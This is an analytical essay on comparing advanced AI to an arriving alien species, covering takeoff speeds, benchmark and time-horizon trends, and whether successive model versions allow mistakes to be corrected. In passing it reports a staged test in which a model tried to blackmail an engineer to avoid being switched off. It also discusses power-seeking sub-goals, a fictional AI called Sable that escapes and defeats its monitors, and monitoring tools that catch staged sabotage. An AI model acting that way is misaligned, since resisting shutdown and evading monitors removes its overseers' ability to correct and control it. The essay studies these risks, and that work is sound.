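# Gradual, human-built AI and the comparison with an alien arrival

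## The comparison and what it is meant to show

Since at least 2014, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have compared it to an alien species on its way to Earth. They argue that if astronomers learned that beings cleverer than humans would arrive within a few decades, governments and scientists would start preparing at once. Several companies are now trying to build something cleverer than humans, perhaps sooner than that. Those who make the comparison conclude that people should be preparing for AI with the same urgency, but mostly are not.

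The comparison with an alien arrival leaves out several ways AI differs from an alien fleet. AI comes in successive versions from known makers, who decide at least in part how it behaves and sell it to offices and schools while they work on the next version. Some of these differences may give people more time and control than they would have against aliens, while others may make AI the harder problem. Sorting them requires care about what people wanted to prove with the comparison.

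### The main versions

On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent, prompted by a new science-fiction film. They asked whether humanity, if a superior alien civilisation sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades," would reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on." They thought it probably wouldn't, yet that was more or less how the world was treating AI. In an earlier version, which Wei quoted in *We should take Skynet seriously* on 22 April, the aliens send a text message. The four scientists' complaint was quite narrow. They said that little serious research on the risks went on outside four non-profit institutes, which they named.

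Russell told a better version of the joke in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Aliens email humanity to give thirty to fifty years' notice of their arrival, and humanity sends an out-of-office reply.

At the CogX festival in London on 12 September 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a version of the comparison with a shorter warning, asking the audience to imagine an alien species arriving in five years (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). He said the aliens might be nice and might cure cancer, but they would take away human control of the world, and people "would be terrified". Harari said this was the present situation, except that the threat was "coming from California".

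Geoffrey Hinton has compared AI to aliens more often than anyone, and in more than one way. He is a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI. In an interview for The Spectator's *We may be history* (2023), just after leaving Google, he said that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised it "because they speak very good English". In this version the aliens have already arrived, so there is no journey or countdown.

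Two years later, Hinton compared AI to an alien fleet still in space. The remark seems to come from his interview with Andrew Keen for the Keen On podcast episode *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, released around mid-August 2025. The episode notes paraphrase him as saying that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. Because this wording is the podcast's summary, its details deserve little weight. Still, the hostile intent of an invasion fleet is new, since the message of 2014 left the aliens' intentions open and Harari allowed that they might be kind.

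Hinton doesn't always use the alien comparison. In a public interview in July 2025, which Digital Watch published as *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compared AI to a tiger cub, cuddly and fun to watch, whose owner "better worry a lot about what happens when it grows up". Unlike an arriving alien, a tiger cub already lives with its owner, who chose to keep it. Hinton gave a lecture under the same title as the interview at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 26 May 2026, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026). He returned to the alien comparison in a newspaper interview in October 2026, from which Constantin (2026), in *We're creating alien beings*, quoted the line "Now we're creating alien beings" and a warning that people have only a couple of years to adapt.

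That line uses the verb "creating", and Harari's joke about California makes the same point. Both authors know that humans are building the thing they warn about, so an objection that only reminds them of this does not address their argument.

### What the companies are building

The "alien" is, for now, a piece of software. Engineers call it a model, meaning a very large set of numbers together with a fixed procedure for combining them. When someone types a question, the procedure turns it into numbers, combines them with those in the set, and produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary today. Only a few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, whose success was recent news when Harari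 spoke, runs on one of these models.

The company sets the numbers in the model by training, an automatic process that starts from random values. In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text with the next word hidden and gives every possible word a probability. Say the text is "the capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 5 per cent. For each number in the model, an algorithm works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have raised that probability, and adjusts the number slightly in that direction. After a huge number of these adjustments, over a large share of the text on the internet, the model predicts well. It has also picked up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these help with prediction. In later stages, the company gives the model tasks, and people or other programs grade its attempts. A method called reinforcement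 learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high grade.

The makers therefore choose the text, the tasks and the graders, but they do not write the resulting skills and habits line by line, and they discover many of them later by testing. Louis Rosenberg, a technology entrepreneur who compared AI to aliens in VentureBeat, concluded that the inner workings of such a mind are "far too complex for us to comprehend". Hinton was more moderate in an interview that Heren reported in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*. He said that people understand "quite a bit about how it's working but not nearly enough", and do not understand how to make it safe.

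Hinton also finds the word "alien" apt because of how AI models can share knowledge. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a model, and what one copy learns the others can have almost at once. People pass on knowledge by talking, which Hinton told The Spectator is "a slow and painful business". Faced with a rare case, a digital doctor might draw on a hundred million patients, while a human doctor would be lucky to have seen one such case before.

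The comparison is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and not about the chatbots of 2023 or today's frontier models. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, noted in November 2026 that nobody had reached it yet. Hinton thought, however, that the field was close to a stage at which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. Hawking and the others credited this idea to the mathematician Irving Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. If that happened, superintelligence could arrive much sooner.

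Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend, and also the work of achieving this. A badly aligned system need not hate anybody. Hinton explains this with the example of a traveller who wants to get from Switzerland to North America and so has the sub-goal of getting to an airport. A system that can form sub-goals may also work out that more power would help with nearly any goal. It then has a reason to seek power, even though no one gave it that reason.

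Deployment is putting a model to use, either inside the firm that made it or among the public. Harari told developers at CogX that building something does not oblige them to deploy it. People have no similar choice about aliens that are already on their way.

### The argument step by step

Without the spaceships, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An intelligence more capable than humans will probably exist within years, or at most a few decades.
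2. If aliens of that kind were due on that schedule, people would prepare urgently, and they would be right to.
3. AI resembles the aliens in the respects that make preparation urgent.
4. So people should prepare urgently for AI.

The first premise is a forecast, and its dates have moved closer. The 2014 version of the comparison had the aliens arriving in a few decades. In 2023 Hinton put AI smarter than humans at "maybe 20 years, maybe five years" away, and Harari gave humanity five, ten or thirty more years in control. By October 2026 Hinton spoke of a couple of years to adapt. These figures do not all measure the same thing, and none was calculated. Hinton also predicted in 2016 that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years, and has since admitted he was wrong by a factor of about three.

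Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, goes further and says that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. He particularly objected to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, calling it "not grounded on science". Hinton more or less concedes this. According to the Keen On notes, he explained that the number means nobody has a clue. But the reply to Huang, as Constantin reported it, was that nobody would board a bus that had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. That seems right, so the first premise can be weaker than it looks. A serious chance of superintelligence within a couple of decades would be enough, just as astronomers would get to work if they saw a smudge in the telescope that might be a fleet.

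The comparison does not establish that chance, though. A fleet seen through a telescope already exists, and a second observatory can check the sighting, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet. The case for expecting it rests on the pace of recent progress and on the four scientists' point in The Independent that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does. The comparison should not make that case more convincing to a reader who finds it weak.

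The second premise conflates what people would do with what they ought to do. Harari's evidence is that people would be terrified. He may be right, but no one has been able to test this, and terrified people do not reliably prepare well. Part of the comparison's appeal is emotional. In the abstract for a talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton promised to speculate on why the public is not more scared of an AI takeover, and comparing AI to an invasion fleet is one way to make people more scared. The argument needs only the claim that preparing would be the right response, whether or not people are afraid.

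Harari defends the comparison by arguing that even friendly aliens would end up running the world. Hinton supports this by asking how many cases there are of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a much less intelligent one. The only example he could offer The Spectator was a baby controlling its mother, who can't bear the crying, and the gap in intelligence there is not large. Hinton's question is a good one, but it draws on a small sample, and in none of the familiar cases did the less intelligent party build the more intelligent one. The sample justifies worry but cannot settle how a designed intelligence would behave.

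People who make the comparison also assume, usually without saying so, that people are not already preparing enough. That was easy to believe in 2014 but is less obvious now. In October 2026 Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. The complaint is now about the amount of preparation. Hinton told Kennedy that "we're not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to share the planet with a superintelligence. That may well be true, but showing it would require counting money and researchers, and imagining an alien fleet does not help with that.

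### What the picture brings along with it

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that AI is similar in the respects that matter. The picture of aliens can mislead here, because a fleet has five features that are not in the premises. It arrives suddenly, and the minds aboard it are finished before anyone meets them. Their origin was not a human choice, no human shaped their character, and they have no prior place in human society. One can find out which of these features the argument needs by removing them one at a time and asking whether people should still prepare.

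The argument for preparing depends on time being short, not on the aliens arriving suddenly. If they came in small ships, one every few months, each crew cleverer than the last, it would still be wise to prepare if the cleverest crews were likely to land before people were ready. Harari made the argument in these terms at CogX, saying that humans are very adaptable, "but it takes time, and we don't have this time". In Harari's illustration, evolution needed ages to get from an amoeba to a dinosaur, but AI might get from its amoeba to its T. rex in ten or twenty years. Suddenness does change the kind of preparation that makes sense, because people could learn something from the first small ships before later ones arrived, whereas they would need to have everything ready before a fleet that landed all at once.

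The comparison also does not require the visitor to arrive with a finished mind, as the tiger cub shows. A visitor that keeps gaining ability after it lands might call for more preparation than one that has stopped, because measuring its ability on the first day would not be enough.

Hinton's aliens of 2023 already have a place in human society. They live among people and speak the language. Hinton says this makes them harder to notice, but it does not make them safe. Rosenberg argued in VentureBeat that a mind built on Earth would be more dangerous than one from afar, because it would know people so well. Whether or not he is right, the case for preparing does not depend on the newcomers being strangers.

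People would have to prepare for aliens because they could not prevent them from existing. With AI they could, at least in principle, build something else, build it later, or not build it. The reason to prepare is just as strong in both cases. Someone raising a tiger has as much reason to put up a strong fence as someone who hears that a tiger is loose nearby, but the owner also has other options. The people who use the alien comparison want to take such options with AI. In 2023 Harari proposed denying bots freedom of speech, forbidding AI to pass itself off as human, and taxing large AI investments to pay for regulation. Hinton wants to slow development down. If these measures work, it will be because people can influence how AI is developed, which they could not do with an alien arrival.

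The remaining feature, character, is the one the argument comes closest to needing. If humans had chosen the aliens' goals and could be sure they had chosen well, they would have little to prepare for beyond the disruption of the landing. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, holds a similar view of AI. In the Digital Watch transcript, the interviewer Nicholas Thompson summarised it to Hinton as the view that language models are useful tools and would have bad intentions only if someone designed them in.

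Hinton answered with the case of a language model that had tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to switch it off, though nobody had trained it to do that. Testers had staged the scene and the engineer was fictional, so the case is poor evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. It is decent evidence for the smaller claim that training on human writing can leave a model with behaviour its makers never asked for. This does not mean the makers have no say. Hinton evidently thinks they have some, since he has called for "intelligent design of these beings" in an interview that CEOInterviews excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*.

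So the third premise requires only that nobody can yet be confident what character an AI will end up with, even if humans shaped it. If a company got nine-tenths of a model's character exactly as it wanted, urgent work would remain if the last tenth covered how the model behaves when someone tries to switch it off.

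## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean, and which describes AI

People call a change sudden for at least four different reasons, and some of these apply to AI much better than others. Because AI software comes out in numbered versions, it looks gradual compared with an alien fleet that lands on a single day, which is plainly sudden.

A change can be fast, with a lot happening in a short time. It can be discontinuous, with a large jump above the earlier trend. It can come without warning, when nobody has usable evidence of it beforehand. It can also surprise the public, whatever specialists knew.

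Each of these can occur without the others. An epidemic in which cases double every three days is fast but has no jumps, and doctors who count cases can see weeks ahead that the hospitals will fill. A new bridge makes a jump, because crossing the river takes an hour by ferry until opening day and five minutes afterwards, but the opening surprises nobody because the town has watched the construction for years. Arsenic can build up in a village well over decades, without a jump, and give no warning to people who can't taste it. A population can age slowly for fifty years, with every census recording the change, and voters can still be surprised when the pension fund runs short.

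The alien fleet's arrival is abrupt, since there are no aliens on Earth one day and a great many the next. But the message that Hawking and the others imagined gives people a few decades' notice, and the argument works only because they know what is coming and do little about it.

The four kinds of suddenness also cause different problems. Speed leaves less time to respond, and a jump makes experience with earlier versions a poorer guide to the next one. If there is no warning, people have no reason to start preparing. Public surprise is mostly a political problem, because legislators rarely act on a danger their voters haven't heard of.

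### A "slow" takeoff can be very fast

Researchers mostly debate the speed of AI in terms of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The labels can mislead because researchers define them differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used "slow" for something much quicker in his 2018 post *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

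In terms of growth rates, an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, and one that doubles in a year grows by 100 per cent. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double. So what Christiano calls a slow takeoff, and Bostrom would have called a moderate one, would mean four years of growth at about six times today's rate, followed by even faster growth.

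Christiano thinks the disagreement is mostly about the time before anyone builds powerful general AI. People who expect a slow takeoff think weaker systems will already have transformed the world by then, while those who expect a fast one think something will keep the weaker systems from mattering much.

Progress without any jump can still come out as a fast takeoff, or nearly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works with a simple model in which AI output triples every year and comes on top of human output. With human output fixed at 100, the sums are:

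| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output follows one smooth curve throughout, yet economic growth rises from an ordinary 2 per cent to 100 per cent in four years. Total output rises by 98 per cent between year 1 and year 5, just short of the four-year doubling that would have made this a slow takeoff. Anyone who watched only the economy would have seen nothing remarkable until year 3.

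Economic output may also be a late signal. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could push events past the point of no return before economic growth picks up at all. And if firms adopt AI slowly, output could stay near its old path until very capable systems exist. The takeoff would then count as fast even though the technology had improved smoothly. Christiano's test is a good way to judge how strange ordinary life will have become before superintelligence arrives, but it is not much use for finding jumps in what AI can do.

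### How large the jumps have been

AI Impacts measures jumps more directly, by how many years progress at the earlier rate would have taken to cover the same ground. If the best score on a test has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system beats it by 20 points, the jump equals ten years of progress. If the score had been rising by 20 points a year, the same jump would equal only one year. A fast-moving field can therefore improve by large amounts without much of a discontinuity.

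Epoch AI, a research group, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous best of 169. At that rate, the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress. This is an upper limit on how far the model was ahead of the trend, because the trend would have produced part of the gain in the time since the previous record.

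The uncertainty in the scores is nearly as large as the step. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI later put at 169. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a range from 159 to 166. The top score rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, about twice what the trend would give, but two releases on a shifting scale are weak evidence that the trend has steepened.

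A larger jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. The better of the two scored 136.6 in Epoch AI's table, up from the previous record of 130.0. Models without reasoning were gaining about 6 points a year, so the increase equaled about thirteen months of progress at that rate. Subtracting the twelve weeks since the previous record leaves a jump of between ten and eleven months, which is a real but modest discontinuity.

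The later change matters more, because the whole line got steeper. Epoch AI calculates that growth in its index sped up by 90 per cent in 2024, and that growth in a separate measure, the length of tasks AI can do, sped up by 40 per cent. The change may be narrower than it looks, because of the four measures Epoch AI compared, the three that accelerated were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply.

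*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree on a thermometer represents the same rise in temperature. Without one, nobody can really say whether a model was a big leap or a small step. Counting in years avoids part of the problem, because it measures when models would have reached a score, not how much the score is worth. But an ordinary five-point gain might still include a new and dangerous ability, and the index wouldn't show it.

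### From hours to months of work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. It gives the same tasks, most of them in software, to models and to skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

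If that doubling time held, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) after 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months. It would reach a working year (2,000 hours) after 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. This is not a forecast, because nothing guarantees that the doubling will continue. A model with a one-year horizon would also still fail at half of the year-long tasks.

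The starting point is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size shifts both dates by about four months, so a horizon of one working month could be five months away or fourteen.

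METR has also changed the tasks since 2025. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less (METR 2026), so they could no longer test the best models properly. Early in 2026 METR added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, and in November it added much longer and more open-ended work. The one hour of 2025 and the 27 hours of 2026 come from different tests, so those two numbers alone don't give a reliable trend. After the first change, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not come by November 2026.

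Even within one test, equal multiples of the time horizon can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Progress can thus appear to speed up just because models are on an easy stretch of the scale. Above half an hour, the relation between task length and difficulty is much more regular, which is somewhat reassuring about the present figures.

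The tasks also suit AI unusually well, because success on most of them is easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's index.

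With those limits, the record so far shows fast, accelerating and nearly continuous progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described the same combination a year earlier. Progress on METR's tasks was then about 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, yet several very large training runs had not produced any very large jumps.

Anyone could have had warning of AI's overall progress by extending the trend lines, but nobody can tell from them which new ability will arrive at which score. When OpenAI published a chart of its models' progress in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A trend can also shock people even when it is years old. In February 2026, Coast FM's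 *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood after a new METR result as going "from feverish to panicked", though METR's chart had shown exponential growth for many months.

### Signs of a coming break

A record of near-continuous progress does not rule out a jump next year. The most striking evidence for one is the chart Yudkowsky was talking about. It plots pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training and can also be expressed as perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist published the firm's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that rivals would adopt the measure for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. On those lines,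 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This is a bend in the line, not a single jump, but a bend that sharp would disrupt plans almost as much. It may have an ordinary explanation. The forum writer gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 in much the same way. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits this account, since by this measure GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The factor of seven would then be due in large part to the flat years before the bend. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI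 concedes that it used only a small amount of text for the test.

Better prediction does not translate directly into ability either. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it has no effect on the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers see a break in OpenAI's loss figures but none in Epoch's index or a second capability index. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. So far, a sharp change in loss has not clearly produced a sharp change in what the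 models can do.

AI has also started to do AI research, which is another reason to expect a break. Better models speed up the research that produces better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this loop inside a leading firm. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

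If the finding is right, the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, derives this in steps:

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
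2. Better methods in turn need both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output goes with the square root of each, so with the same computing power it takes 4 to 9 times the labour to get 2 to 3 times the output.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the figure must be higher still, maybe 10.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12, which is surprisingly close to the estimate. But each step of the estimate rests on a rough assumption, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Each improvement in AI makes research faster but also makes the next improvement harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if the gain in speed outpaces the growing difficulty. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,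 takes the possibility seriously enough to write that firms must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested experimentally how much faster new models make research. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times between models released four months apart. This was a pilot with one task, of a kind that suits AI well, and establishing a trend would take several repetitions with new models.

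nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, offered a different reading of the Anthropic figures in November 2026. OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index doubled its pace once, in 2024, when reasoning models came in. No one credited AI researchers for that, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's pace doubled once too, about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning at a later date. On the public evidence that seems at least as plausible as the feedback story, though METR saw evidence that the public has not.

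Firms also keep stronger models in house, which can make smooth progress look like steps. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, November 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing from 2008. OpenAI's loss chart also includes an internal model ahead of anything on sale. If a firm's best model improves steadily by 14 points a year on Epoch's index and the firm releases a version every six months, customers will see a step of 7 points twice a year. If the firm held a model back for a year, they would see a step of 14. Secrecy can therefore deprive outsiders of warning and surprise the public even when there is no discontinuity.

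### Whether the case for catastrophe needs a jump

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier takes the danger seriously but says the book hardly defends its most important premise. In the first version of the review, Collier identified that premise as an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, and called it "load-bearing for everything that follows".

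Collier argues that Yudkowsky and Soares can be so sure of failure only if today's models are too unlike a superintelligence to teach people anything about it. That would take a radical break, but progress has followed fairly predictable curves. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent plenty of time in between. Collier thinks people will get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. LeCun finds similar reassurance in gradual progress.

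The AI safety researcher Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that most of the book's main claims, such as the claim that nobody can reliably give an AI good values, do not depend on speed. In the book's own story, an AI named Sable defeats humanity before it can improve itself much. Harms also objected that Collier seemed to treat "continuous" as meaning "slow". *AI 2027* extends a fairly predictable trend and still arrives at an intelligence explosion. On Harms's account, Yudkowsky regards present safety work as insufficient rather than irrelevant. A problem can be too hard to solve in time even when AI improves smoothly.

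Commenting as Clara, Collier admitted to having picked the "most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". Collier's review in Asterisk now refers to fast takeoff instead, and adds that Yudkowsky denies depending on that either. But Collier still held that the book needs a pretty radical discontinuity between the first truly general AI and the systems before it, because its conclusion is so strong. Collier would accept that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, but thought that proving every current plan must fail requires proving that lessons from weaker systems will not carry over.

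Participants then discussed whether Sable's story contains a jump. Collier described Sable as waking up one night with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter answered that earlier models in the story had already had such thoughts and only lacked the skill to act on them, and that the technical advances behind Sable are no bigger than those between real generations of models. The commenter also corrected Collier's claim that Sable invents the private code in which it reasons, since its engineers built that in. A third participant accepted the correction but pointed out that Sable later develops a new way of thinking. This is a jump for the people monitoring Sable, because it makes Sable more capable and defeats their tools at the same moment.

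A river may rise by only a centimetre an hour, but if it tops its flood wall, the flood begins at a particular moment. Harms is right that AI's abilities could likewise rise smoothly past the point at which it can overpower people, so the case for serious danger does not depend on a sudden jump in ability. But to be certain of disaster, one would have to know that people cannot strengthen their defences in time and that no smaller failure will come first. Collier adds that no single level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because the outcome also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) finds the same gap, noting that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is past the point of no return. Whether progress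 is smooth does not settle whether people get only one try at the decisive test.

### What would tell the views apart

Some of these disputes should get easier to settle over the next year or two. If gw is right that OpenAI worked through a backlog of research, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. If AI's own research caused the change, the loss should keep falling at least as fast. Anthropic's scores offer a similar test. If nostalgebraist is right, they should follow a straight line at the new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. The compounding loop Cotra describes would instead make them accelerate again. Repeating METR's experiment with each new model would also help, because a compounding loop requires the speed-up to keep growing.

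In a discontinuity, one model would score at least as high as the trend predicted for a year later. The gap would appear on several measures at once and be larger than the error in the scores. Outsiders could confirm a discontinuity only if firms published the dates and scores of their internal models, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish it from the release of a model that a firm had hidden for a long time.

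Christiano expects world growth to climb well above 3 per cent while AI still needs human researchers. If growth were still about 3 per cent when AI became able to run AI research on its own, there would be little time left for a four-year doubling of world output, and the takeoff would probably be fast in his sense.

The useful evidence for the argument between Collier and Harms is how well safety methods carry over from one model to the next. Suppose a monitoring tool catches 95 of 100 staged sabotage attempts by one model. If it catches 93 by the next model and 90 by the one after that, lessons are carrying over. If it drops from 95 to 20, that is the break Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A slow decline would be weaker evidence than a collapse, however, because a method can keep working until models pass some threshold and then fail.

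## Successive versions and the chance to correct mistakes

Aliens would arrive fully formed, and nobody could test an early version of them, reject it and wait for a better one. AI companies do roughly that with their models several times a year. They test a model before release, hold it back if it does badly, and replace it if problems appear later. This is why many people are fairly calm about advanced AI. They expect engineers to make it safe the way they made other machines safe, by fixing what goes wrong.

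The argument has four premises:

1. Faults that would be dangerous in a very capable model show up first in weaker ones.
2. The makers notice these faults.
3. Their repairs still work in stronger models.
4. No model does irreversible harm before its makers have repaired it.

If all four are true, makers will always first encounter a dangerous fault in a model that can't do lasting damage with it. Near-continuous progress in recent years makes the argument more plausible but doesn't prove any part of it. A model can be only slightly better than the last one and still have a fault the last one lacked.

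### LeCun's aircraft

In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun mocked the fear that people will switch on a slightly faulty superintelligence and immediately lose control of it. LeCun compared this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests, put a thousand people aboard and hope it doesn't blow up. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise, and LeCun thinks the same will be true of AI. *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* quotes another version, in which worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, because engineers can't make an engine safe before somebody has a design for it.

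LeCun expects human-level AI to be developed in stages. It is "not going to be an event", he told Nicholas Thompson in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), because systems at the level of a rat or a cat will come first and give people time. The Decoder's *Here's how we get to superhuman AI, according to Meta's Yann LeCun* describes the later stages, in which engineers scale these systems up to the level of a dog or a crow and adjust the guardrails as they go. LeCun uses "guardrail" to mean a built-in constraint that prevents the system from choosing any action that would violate it. He still held this view on 12 October 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, when he told an audience in Seoul that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

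Aviation fits the first three premises well. Suppose the blades of a new engine crack after 2,000 hours of flight. An engine fails, investigators recover the pieces, the maker changes the alloy, and the new alloy also works in the larger engine that comes out five years later. The fourth premise is only partly true of aviation, because the deaths are irreversible but every crash leaves people alive who can fix the fault. TIME's editors pointed out in a note to LeCun's answer that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of passengers.

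Thompson raised a different objection, that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries while AI has hardly any rules. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. That was a fair description of most chatbots in July 2025, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 less well, because they can work on their own for hours and get into other people's computers.

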